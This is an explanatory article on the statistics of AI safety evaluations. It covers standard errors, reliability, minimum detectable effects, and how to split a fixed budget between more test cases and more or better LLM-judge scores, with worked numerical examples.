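# Better Scorers or More Test Cases: How to Spend a Fixed AI Evaluation Budget

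## Scores, errors and the smallest detectable difference

An AI safety evaluation runs an AI system on a set of test cases, grades each answer for unsafe behaviour and reports a summary, usually the share of answers that failed. A test case is one prompt, question or scenario. The scorer grades the answers. It can be an answer key, a human grader or an LLM judge, which is a second language model working from written instructions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% of them reduce safety to pass/fail rates.

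Both the cases and the scorer add error. Another set of cases would have given a different percentage, and so would another judge, or the same judge on another run. An evaluator can spend money to reduce either error, but spending more on cases leaves less for better grading. Educational testers have faced the same choice for about a century, with essay questions and human raters instead of prompts and language models, and most of their measurement theory applies to AI evaluation.

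Suppose a company has two versions of a chat assistant, A and B, and wants to know whether B complies with harmful requests less often. It sends the same 400 harmful requests to both, and an LLM judge marks each reply as acceptable or as a failure. A fails on 40 requests (10%) and B on 24 (6%). The company has enough money left to add a few hundred more requests, including their replies and verdicts, or to get a second verdict on every reply, use a stronger judge, or have a person check a sample of the verdicts. The best choice depends on how much of the uncertainty about the four-point gap comes from the requests and how much from the judge.

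### True score, random error and bias

In classical test theory, the oldest body of measurement theory in education, every observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E (X = T + E). Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average score over endless repetitions of the same measurement procedure. They do not use the term in its more natural sense, the real amount of whatever the test is meant to measure.

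The investigator has to decide what counts as a repetition. If it means running the same judge again on the same 400 requests, only the randomness in replies and verdicts counts as error. If it means using 400 new requests, chance differences between the sets of requests count too. If a repetition may use a different judge, differences in severity between judges also count. The error on the same 10% can therefore be small or large, depending on what the company wants to claim.

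Bias, unlike random error, does not average out to zero over repetitions. A judge that treats every mention of a weapon as a failure will raise A's percentage on every run, so the average of a thousand runs will be too high by the same amount. Lee and Harris class rater bias as a threat to validity (whether the test measures what it should) and note that reliability calculations rarely include such influences. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but wrong. Adding test cases does not reduce bias and can make it harder to notice. In the simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same as the number of cases grew, while the usual confidence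 intervals, which ignore that error, missed the true value more and more often.

Random error is easier to quantify. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. The standard error is the square root of the variance of an average. It is the typical distance between a measured percentage and its long-run value. For pass/fail scores with failure rate p on n independent cases, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives √(0.10 × 0.90/400), or 1.5 percentage points, for A and 1.2 points for B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate, so A's runs from about 7% to 13%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

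Published safety tests are often smaller than this one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, reports a median standard error of 4.0 points for a misalignment measure built on 100 decisions. With so few cases, the interval formula itself may be unreliable, because it relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the theorem for intervals with fewer than a few hundred cases, and recommend Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones.

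### Reliability and the length of a test

An error of 1.5 points hardly matters if the systems under study fail on anything from 2% to 60% of cases. If they all sit between 9% and 11%, it swamps the differences. Reliability captures this by comparing the error with the spread of the systems. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, describes it in words as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of the test and raters. As a number, it is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences:

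reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true failure rates of a group of systems have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100. A 50-case test that measures each rate with a standard error of 5 points has an error variance of 25, so its reliability is 100/125, or 0.80. With 100 cases, the error variance halves to 12.5 and reliability rises to 0.89. With 200 cases, reliability reaches 0.94. The second doubling adds twice as many cases as the first but raises reliability by only about half as much.

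The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, gives the same answers without separate knowledge of the two variances. If a test has reliability r and its length changes by a factor k, then

new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For r = 0.80 and k = 2, this is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. The factor k can also be below one. For example, cutting the 50 cases to 25 would lower reliability to 0.67.

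The formula assumes that the added cases resemble the old ones and that their errors are independent. The second assumption is less likely to hold when one LLM judge grades everything, because its biases affect the new cases just as they affected the old. The formula then overstates the benefit of adding cases. A later extension of the theory addresses this by treating test cases and raters as separate sources of error.

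Reliability also depends on how much the tested systems differ. If the same 50 cases are given to ten near-identical versions of one assistant, whose true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, reliability falls from 0.80 to 4/29, about 0.14, although no individual measurement has become worse. An error in percentage points is therefore more useful than a reliability coefficient for choosing between two systems. Classical test theory calculates this error, called the standard error of measurement, as the standard deviation of observed scores times √(1 − reliability). In the example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90 give a standard error of measurement of 1.58 points.

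### Test cases as a sample

Most of these calculations treat the test cases as random draws from a much larger population of cases that someone could have written. Miller (2024) calls this larger population a super-population in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI developer Anthropic. The assumption suits the company's question well enough, because the company wants to know how the two assistants will handle customer requests that are not among the 400 test cases.

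Sometimes, though, evaluators only want to know how a model performs on the listed cases. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives as examples a report of performance on a fixed public benchmark and an audit of a fixed bank of questions. A repeat would use the same problems, so their differences in difficulty are not sampling noise. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% on every run, with no random error, yet the ordinary formula would give a standard error of 2.5 points on 400 problems. Ye also cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that in repeated runs of coding tests, an interval that pools all the runs was roughly twice as wide as needed for the problems in the test, but only about half as wide as needed for problems outside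 it.

Reliability can depend more on whether the test cases are treated as a sample or as the full set of interest than on anything the scorer does. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, reanalyses a Californian science assessment in which students worked through five practical tasks and three raters scored each one from 0 to 4. If the five tasks are treated as a sample from a larger universe of tasks, the reliability coefficient is 0.73. If they are the only tasks of interest, Brennan's formulas give about 0.98 for the same data. Brennan considers the first treatment almost always preferable. That seems right for safety work, because a claim that a system is safe nearly always covers more than the prompts tested. An exception is a check that a patched system resists a fixed list of known attacks.

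The sampling assumption fails more damagingly when nobody drew the cases at random. Safety prompts may come from testers who kept the attacks that worked. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) imitated this kind of selection by giving a response about twice the chance of entering the sample if participants had rejected it, then analysing the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. An evaluator with a large pool of cases can avoid this by sampling from it at random, but if the pool contains only successful attacks, the sample will represent only those.

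Test cases also come in families. One harmful request may appear in ten languages or ten jailbreak templates (fixed wordings meant to get past a system's refusals), and a system that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Miller accounts for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term to the usual variance for how much scores within a family vary together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

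Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, a threefold standard error means that DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. If the company's 400 requests were 40 requests in ten phrasings each, and all ten phrasings always got the same verdict, A's standard error would be 4.7 points instead of 1.5, and paying for an eleventh phrasing of each request would not reduce it.

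### Thresholds and comparisons

The company could use its data to ask whether B fails on fewer than 5% of requests, or whether B fails less often than A. Suppose that, for any system, the judge reports a failure rate three percentage points higher than careful human graders would. If the human graders would put B's rate at 3%, B meets the limit by their standards, but the judge reports 6% and B misses it. If they would put A's rate at 7%, the judge reports 10%, so the gap between A and B is four points either way.

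Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes whatever the two share, including the judge's general leniency or severity and the difficulty of the particular cases. In generalizability theory, which extends classical test theory by separating sources of error, absolute error is the error that matters for a fixed threshold, and relative error is the error that matters for comparisons. In the Californian data, the absolute error variance was 0.13 and the relative error variance was 0.11. They were so close because the raters, who Brennan presumes were well trained with clear rubrics, barely differed in severity. LLM judges may differ much more. A judge that awards fours and fives where another awards twos and threes will distort the level of every score, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter points out, but may still rank the systems identically.

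Random error also makes pass/fail decisions uncertain near the threshold. Brennan calculates that, with eight tasks, one rater and a passing standard of 2 on the 0–4 scale, an examiner can pass a student with 95% confidence only if the student scores at least 2.6, and can fail a student with the same confidence only if the student scores 1.4 or less.

A judge's bias cancels exactly in a comparison only if it shifts both systems' scores by the same amount. A judge that favors one system's style will shift the measured gap in that system's favor. A pass/fail judge can also shrink the gap. If it catches only 80% of true failures (its sensitivity) and never flags an acceptable answer, a four-point gap will measure as 3.2 points.

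Comparing two models also tends to take more cases than bounding the harm rate of one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that a test suite can be large enough to bound one model's harm rate but too small to detect a difference between two. If a system shows no failures on 400 independent cases, its failure rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, provided the judge missed no failures. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% failure rate takes thousands of cases.

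The standard error of the gap is smaller when both systems answer the same cases and the analyst works with the difference on each case. If A and B had answered separate sets of 400 requests, it would be √(1.5² + 1.2²), or 1.9 points. But they answered the same 400. Suppose both failed on 18 requests, A alone failed on 22 and B alone on 6. The requests that both failed or both handled well contribute nothing to the gap, and its standard error falls to 1.3 points. Here, pairing reduces the error as much as doubling the number of cases would. In general, it reduces the variance by 2/n times the covariance between the systems' scores, so it helps whenever the systems tend to do badly on the same cases. Miller calls the reduction "free" and recommends pairing wherever practicable.

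### The minimum detectable effect

An evaluator planning a purchase needs to know in advance what difference a test could find. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a stated probability, its power, at a stated false-positive rate. The usual choices are 80% and 5%. In Miller's formula, for n independent cases and K answers from each system to each case, it is

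δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K) / n)

Here ω² is the variance across cases of the difference between the two systems' expected scores. It is large when A and B struggle with different cases. The terms σ²(A) and σ²(B) measure how much each system's score on the same case varies between attempts. If a judge grades each answer once, these terms also include its scoring noise. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

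Miller's worked example sets the two σ² terms to zero, takes ω² = 1/9 and calculates how many cases would detect a difference of 3 points. The answer is 2.80² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. Miller made a slip in deriving the 1/9, though. The derivation assumes that each system's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12, and that the correlation between the systems is 0.5. Those assumptions give ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which would need only 727 cases. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The slip doesn't affect the formula, and it makes 969 a cautious estimate.

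In a second example from Miller, with 198 cases, ω² = 1/9 and both σ² terms at 1/6, moving from one answer per case to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. An unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6 points, because only more cases reduce the contribution of ω². *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before commissioning an evaluation. If the number of cases is already fixed, it advises solving for the detectable difference and adding a margin for uncertainty in the variance estimates.

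Some papers define a detectable difference as 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, and others as 2.8 times. An observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant. If the true difference is exactly that large, observed differences scatter evenly around it, so half of them fall below the threshold and the test has 50% power. To reach significance 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.80.

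In Miller's example the standard error is 1.07 points, so the smallest detectable difference with the same 969 cases is 2.1 points by the first convention and 3.0 by the second. An evaluator who planned for 3 points with the 1.96 multiplier would buy about 475 cases and have a 50% chance of missing a real difference of that size. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that language models do not mention, uses the 80% definition with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired pass/fail data. By that definition, the smallest detectable gap between A and B on the company's 400 requests is 3.7 points. It would be 5.4 points if each assistant had answered a separate set.

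The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter follows the other convention when it warns that two models whose scores are within two standard errors of measurement, about 3.2 points in its example, may swap ranks if the evaluation is repeated. That margin also describes the error in one model's score. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 2.2 points. An observed gap would need to reach 4.4 points to be significant, and a true gap would need to be 6.3 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

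## When scoring errors are independent: one more score or one more test case

The budget problem is simplest when a judge's errors are pure noise. Repeated scores of the same answer vary around an average, and the error on one answer doesn't help predict the error on the next. Errors that a judge repeats from case to case have to be analyzed differently.

Suppose an evaluator runs a system once on each of n test cases and has the judge score every answer k times. Let Vw be the scoring noise, the variance among scores of the same answer. Let Vb be the variation between cases, meaning the variance of the average scores that the answers would get over endless rescoring. Averaging k scores divides Vw by k, and averaging over n cases divides everything by n:

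error variance = (Vb + Vw/k) / n

Let cs be the price of a case, including the system's run on it, and cj the price of one score. The total cost is then

cost = n(cs + k·cj)

An extra test case reduces both parts of the error, whereas an extra score per case reduces only the second part but may be much cheaper.

### The best number of scores per case

A budget B pays for n = B/(cs + k·cj) cases. Substituting this into the error variance gives

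error variance = (Vb + Vw/k)(cs + k·cj) / B

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms: Vb·cs, Vw·cj, k·Vb·cj and Vw·cs/k. The first two do not depend on k. The third grows with k and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal. Solving for k gives

k* = √((Vw/Vb) × (cs/cj))

Repeated scoring is therefore worthwhile when the judge is noisy relative to the differences between cases, or when cases are expensive relative to scores. The best number of scores per case doesn't depend on the budget, so an evaluator with ten times the money should buy ten times as many cases and score each one as often as before.

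The number of scores must be a whole number. Going from one score to two adds Vb·cj to the sum and saves half of Vw·cs, so the second score is worthwhile only if Vw·cs is more than twice Vb·cj, or equivalently if k*² > 2. A third score is worthwhile if k*² > 6, a fourth if k*² > 12, and in general score number k + 1 if k*² > k(k + 1). Rounding k* to the nearest whole number can therefore give the wrong answer. For example, a k* of 1.45 rounds to one but calls for two scores, because its square is 2.10. *Reliability and Identifiability in Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the same rule to simulated populations, notes that the best whole number is always one of the two neighbours of k*.

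Statisticians know this as the allocation rule for two-stage sampling. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to Cochran (1977) and applies it to AI research agents. The agents turned each research idea into several programs and trained each program with three random seeds, so programs correspond to test cases and seeds to scores. Seeds mattered little, since between 69% and 83% of the complete programs reached the same accuracy on all three. A second seed would be worth running only if a new program cost about 13 times as much as a training run in one set-up, or 9.5 times in the other.

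For example, suppose a judge rates harmfulness from 0 to 10, with Vb = 4 and Vw = 2. In practice, these figures come from a small pilot. If a prompt and its reply cost $0.02 and a score costs $0.01, then k*² = (2/4) × 2 = 1, and one score per case is best. If each case is instead a long agent run costing $10, and each score of its transcript costs $0.20, then k*² = (2/4) × 50 = 25, and five scores per case are best.

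| Setting and budget | Scores per case | Price per case | Cases bought | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap prompts, $12 | 1 | $0.03 | 400 | 0.122 |
| Cheap prompts, $12 | 2 | $0.04 | 300 | 0.129 |
| Agent runs, $2,040 | 1 | $10.20 | 200 | 0.173 |
| Agent runs, $2,040 | 2 | $10.40 | 196 | 0.160 |
| Agent runs, $2,040 | 5 | $11.00 | 185 | 0.154 |
| Agent runs, $2,040 | 10 | $12.00 | 170 | 0.157 |

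For agent runs, adding a second score per run achieves about 70% of the available gain, and anything from three to ten scores does nearly as well as five, so an evaluator with only a rough idea of Vw and Vb loses little. With a single score per run, matching the five-score design would take about 252 runs, costing $2,570.

For pass/fail verdicts, Vw is half the share of answers whose verdict changes between one scoring and the next. If a judge fails 10% of answers and changes its verdict on 4% of all answers, Vw is 0.02. The total variance of a single verdict is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so Vb is 0.07. A second verdict is then worthwhile only if a case costs more than seven times as much as a verdict. If the judge instead changed its verdict on 12% of answers, a second verdict would be worthwhile whenever a case cost more than a verdict.

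### Paying for a less noisy scorer

Another way to spend money on scoring is to use a better scorer. With one score per case, the error variance is (Vb + Vw)(cs + cj)/B, so for a fixed budget B, a more expensive but less noisy scorer is the better choice if it lowers (Vb + Vw)(cs + cj).

Suppose a stronger judge costs five times as much per score and has a quarter of the noise, so that Vw falls from 2 to 0.5. For the cheap prompts, switching to it raises the product from 6 × $0.03 = 0.18 to 4.5 × $0.07 = 0.32, so it isn't worth the price. For the agent runs, switching lowers the product from 6 × $10.20 = 61.2 to 4.5 × $11 = 49.5. But averaging five scores from the cheaper judge also costs $1 per run, and it lowers the product slightly further, to 4.4 × $11 = 48.4. If two judges differ only in price and noise, the better one to call repeatedly is the one with the lower price times noise. Here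 that is the cheaper judge, at $0.20 × 2 = 0.4 compared with $1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the stronger one.

The same product gives the most that anyone should pay for a scorer with no noise at all, compared with a single score from the present judge:

highest price = (1 + Vw/Vb)(cs + cj) − cs

This comes to 2.5 cents per score for the cheap prompts and $5.30 for the agent runs. A perfectly consistent human grader at $5 per answer would be far too expensive for the cheap prompts and just worth the money for the agent runs, though five cheap scores would still be better value.

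With pass/fail scores, the variance of a single verdict is always p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. A steadier judge with the same failure rate therefore lowers Vw and raises Vb by the same amount. By the product rule, such a judge is never worth paying more for if it scores each answer once.

A better pass/fail judge is worth paying for because it changes the measured rates. If two systems have true failure rates of 10% and 6%, a judge that misses a random fifth of the failures shrinks the gap from 4 points to 3.2. The variance shrinks too, but an evaluator comparing the systems on separate sets of cases would still need about 27% more cases to detect the difference. It would therefore be worth paying up to 27% more per case for a judge that catches every failure. At the prices above, that is up to 1.8 cents per verdict for the cheap prompts and about $3 for the agent runs.

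### A new answer or a new score

So far the system has answered each case once. Language models usually give a different answer when they run again, and the formula has counted that variation as part of Vb. Separating it gives three sources of error: differences between cases (Vc), differences between answers to the same case (Va) and scoring noise (Vw). With m answers per case and k scores per answer,

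error variance = (Vc + Va/m + Vw/(m·k)) / n

*DepthBenchCAD* (2026) uses the same three-level structure, with several programs generated from each template and each program checked in a sample of states.

Rescoring an old answer averages out only Vw. Scoring a new answer once averages out Va as well, but the evaluator has to pay for another run of the system. Generating a short chat reply may cost less than scoring it, in which case rescoring makes little sense. For an agent that works for an hour, rescoring the transcript may be the only repeat the evaluator can afford.

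If cc is the price of creating a case and ca the price of an answer, the best numbers follow the same square-root pattern:

m* = √((Va/Vc) × (cc/ca)) and k* = √((Vw/Va) × (ca/cj))

Suppose experts charge $200 to write each agent scenario, each run costs $8 and each score costs $0.20, with Vc = 3, Va = 1 and Vw = 2. The formulas give 2.9 runs per scenario and 8.9 scores per run. On the same budget, three runs with nine scores each give 37% lower error variance than one run with one score. If a scenario cost only $2 to create, m* would be below one, so the evaluator should run each scenario once and use the earlier two-part rule to choose the number of scores.

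In Miller's example, which uses assumed variances, getting ten answers to each of 198 questions instead of one lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. These were new answers, not repeated scores of the same answer. The example also holds the number of questions fixed, which makes resampling look better by leaving out the option of adding questions. If each system's 1,980 answers had gone to different questions, the minimum detectable effect would have been 4.2 points. About 609 questions answered once would match 198 answered ten times. The ten-answer design costs less than the 609-question design only if a new question costs more than about 3.3 times as much as getting and scoring one answer from each system.

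Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, in paired comparisons, variation between answers to the same question usually exceeded variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers, so Va/Vc was more than 4. For two training runs from the same starting point, compared on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from questions was about a sixth of the standard error from answers, a ratio Va/Vc of about 36. At a ratio of 4, a second answer per case is worth buying once a new case costs more than half as much as an answer, and at a ratio of 36, once it costs more than an eighteenth as much.

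These results make resampling look better than the single-system formula suggests. Pairing removes the difficulty that two systems share, which shrinks Vc but leaves the randomness in their answers. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with single answers. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so these figures measure the benefit of rerunning a system, not of rescoring its answers with an LLM judge.

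Some evaluators try to remove noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller warns against this for the system under test. If a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance between repeated answers disappears. But the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and resampling can no longer reduce any of it. The average score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 67% to 75%. The same arithmetic applies to a judge. At temperature zero, it gives the same verdict every time, so scoring a close call again can't reduce the error.

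When a model answers in a single token without reasoning first, Miller's preferred alternative is to read the probability it gives to each possible answer. One call then gives the average that endless resampling would approach. The same method would work for a judge that states its verdict in one token, but not for one that reasons before deciding.

### Fixed test sets and other targets

The formula applies when the evaluator wants to estimate the plain average over a larger population of cases. For other estimates, scoring the same cases again can be worth more.

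One reason to repeat runs or scores is to learn how precise a result is. When the cases are a random sample, one score each is enough for this, because the spread of single scores across cases already includes both Vb and Vw. When the listed cases are the whole target, the spread between them is not error, and single runs cannot show how much the result would change on a repeat. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator who has seen only one run per task cannot know that they agree.

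With a budget of 1,100 outputs, their method runs all 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time to check for disagreement. If few of the pairs disagree, it narrows the confidence interval. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Some repeats are therefore worthwhile for a fixed test set, and repeating a quarter of the tasks was enough here.

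Studies of human raters disagree about whether to rate the same item more than once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2. The formula predicts this if documents cost nothing, because cs and k* are then zero and every rating should go to a new document. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of responses, as many as 100 per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible.

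That second result cannot occur with independent noise and a plain average, so the measure used probably explains it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more responses per item, combined with metrics that are sensitive to how responses are distributed. Such metrics require a good estimate of the disagreement on each item, which one or two responses cannot provide.

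*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows how this works when the quantity being estimated is not a simple average of calls. Part of the noise in each item's estimate is inversely proportional to the number of repeats, so for a fixed total number of calls, this part is the same however the calls are divided among items. Another part is inversely proportional to the square of the number of repeats, which favours more repeats per item. The best design therefore lies somewhere between one call on every item and many calls on a few. This complication matters for evaluators who report how often people or judges disagree, but not for those who report a failure rate.

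### Sending more judge calls to the noisy answers

Giving every answer the same number of scores is wasteful if the judge's repeated scores agree on most answers and vary on only a few. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) study how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among a fixed set of answers to minimize the largest error on any answer.

The ROBIN algorithm assumes that the scoring variance of each answer is known. It sends each new scoring call to the answer with the highest ratio of variance to calls already made, so the number of calls each answer receives ends up proportional to its variance. Because the variances are actually unknown, a second algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first scores every answer an equal number of times. It then follows the same rule using a conservative upper estimate of each variance, so that it doesn't stop scoring an answer just because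 the first few scores happened to agree.

Saha and colleagues compared ROBIN-HOOD with equal allocation on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. They collected 30 scores per answer from each of two small models, for each of four qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and simulated new judge calls by drawing from those scores. With 50,000 calls, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error was 16% to 36% lower than equal allocation's. For helpfulness scored by GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error was 0.27 rating points with ROBIN-HOOD and 0.41 with equal allocation. Even with 100,000 calls, equal allocation's largest error was 0.29.

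The paper concludes that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many calls as equal allocation to reach the same error. The results support this in four of the eight combinations of model and quality. In the other four, ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 calls did somewhat worse than equal allocation with 100,000. The method also needs a large budget before it helps. Its equal-allocation phase used about 20 calls per answer, out of a total budget of 50 or 100 per answer. A typical safety evaluation makes one call per answer. The researchers chose the length of that phase because it worked well in these same experiments, and with a shorter phase the advantage had disappeared by 50,000 calls.

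Allocating calls in proportion to variance makes the score of the worst-measured answer more precise, but it doesn't improve the estimate of an overall failure rate, because the average over all answers has the same variance as under equal allocation. Suppose two answers have scores with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and there are 40 calls to divide between them. Splits of 20 to 20 and 4 to 36 both give the average a variance of 0.125. A split of 10 to 30, in proportion to the standard deviations, gives 0.100. This last rule is called Neyman allocation. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluation in a theory of capability, applies it to repeated queries of the system under test, with a first round of equal sampling to estimate the standard deviations.

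Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, cover both targets in one formula and add a choice of judges with different prices. They prove that the best plan for each answer gives all the calls to the judge with the lowest price times variance, cj × Vw. The best judge can differ from answer to answer. This result agrees with the rule for choosing between a cheap judge and a steady one, because the case price and the variation between cases no longer matter once the answers exist.

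Their algorithm, EST-IVWE, first calls every judge on every answer a set number of times and estimates the variances. It adds a safety margin to each estimate so that a judge that happens to give a few identical scores isn't treated as perfectly consistent. It then spends the remaining budget according to the formula and computes a weighted average in which noisier scores count for less. In simulations with 1,000 answers and ten judges, and on HelpSteer2 scores from three real judges, it beat equal allocation and came close to a version that was given the variances in advance. The three real judges all had the same assumed price, so only the simulations tested the price rule. The hardest simulated case was one in which bad judges were cheap, because price times variance was then nearly the same for every judge.

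Evaluators can also use adaptive rules to decide how often to rerun the system. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a method that keeps sampling where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. It samples more cautiously when measured performance is close to zero and rare successes matter most. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the runs across nine validation settings, with equivalent overall conclusions. Ten runs per item is a generous plan, so an evaluator who already runs each item once has much less to save.

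All of these methods assume a fixed set of test cases. The judge-allocation schemes estimate the score of each existing answer, and even perfect estimates would leave an error of Vb/n in the overall average. These schemes can make better use of a scoring budget, but they do not determine how many cases to include. They also assume that each judge's scores are correct on average. In the HelpSteer2 experiments of Lee and colleagues, the error seemed to level off above zero as the budget grew, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus used as the truth.

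### Budgets and whole numbers in educational testing

Educational testers worked out how to choose together the number of questions and the number of raters decades before LLM judges existed. In 1973, Woodward and Joe showed how to find the most reliable design for a fixed number of observations (one rater's mark on one answer) per student, and the fewest observations needed to reach a given reliability. Their solution used calculus and usually gave fractional numbers of questions and raters, which they rounded.

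Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1988), in *Minimizing the number of observations*, showed that rounding could lead to more observations than necessary. For a reliability of 0.79 in Woodward and Joe's example, the formula gives 7.8 questions and 2.6 raters. Rounding gives eight questions and three raters, or 24 observations per student, but seven questions and three raters also reach 0.79 with 21. Sanders and colleagues replaced the rounding with a systematic search through whole numbers that skips branches that can't beat the best design found so far.

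A fixed number of observations is also an odd constraint, since testing organisations run out of money first. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1989) add prices to the problem in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources*. In their example, an essay question costs $40, having one rater mark all students' answers to one question costs $80, and the budget is $3,000. Calculus gives 8.8 questions and 3.8 raters. A search for whole numbers gives eight questions and four raters, which cost $2,880 and reach a reliability of 0.834.

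Two years later, Sanders and Eggen (1991), in *The Optimum Allocation Of Measurements In Balanced Random Effects Models*, simplified the method and pointed out that the last part of a budget often buys little. When only marking costs money, the best designs within $3,000 cost $2,880 and reach 0.845, while a design with ten questions and three raters costs $2,400 and reaches 0.830.

The essay example differs from the two-part model in one respect. The same raters mark every question, so a rater who favours a particular student favours that student throughout. This adds a third term to the error variance, which only more raters can reduce:

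error variance = 3.421/questions + 1.140/raters + 11.850/(questions × raters)

Without the middle term, the rule for independent errors would apply. It gives k*² = (11.850/3.421) × (40/80) = 1.73, which is below 2, so the best use of $3,000 would be 25 questions with one rater. With the middle term, that design has an error variance of 1.75, compared with 1.08 for eight questions and four raters. The rater's favouritism is the smallest of the three variance components, but including it changes the best number of raters from one to four.

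## Scorer errors that more test cases do not average out

LLM judges can favour particular systems. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and then had the same five models grade every answer from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers and those of Gemini 3 Flash the same average score, 8.02. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini's answers an average of 8.68 and Qwen's 5.99. The gap between the two systems is therefore zero with Qwen as the judge and 2.7 points with Claude. More questions would make both figures more precise without bringing them closer together.

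### A score as a sum of effects

In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, each score is a sum of effects. If every judge grades every system's answer to every test case, the sum is

score = overall mean + system + case + judge + system-by-case + system-by-judge + case-by-judge + remainder

The system effect is the distance of a system's average score from the overall mean. The case and judge effects are defined the same way, and they reflect the difficulty of a case and the leniency of a judge. An interaction is the part of a score that these effects don't predict. In the MT-Bench scores, the overall mean is 8.22, Qwen's answers average 1.09 below it, and the scores Qwen gives as a judge average 0.26 below it. Together these predict that Qwen will give itself 6.87. It gave itself 8.02, so the system-by-judge interaction is +1.15. For the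 same answers, the interaction is −0.71 with Claude as the judge and −0.74 with Gemini.

Let Vs be the variance between systems, Vsc the variance from the system-by-case interaction, and Vsj the variance from the system-by-judge interaction. The remaining variance combines the three-way interaction, Vscj, with scoring noise, Vw. An evaluator can separate these two only by having judges grade the same answers more than once.

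When two systems face the same cases and the same judges, the case, judge and case-by-judge effects cancel out of the comparison. With n cases, J judges and r scores from each judge on each answer, the relative error variance of one system's average is

error variance = Vsc/n + Vsj/J + Vscj/(n·J) + Vw/(n·J·r)

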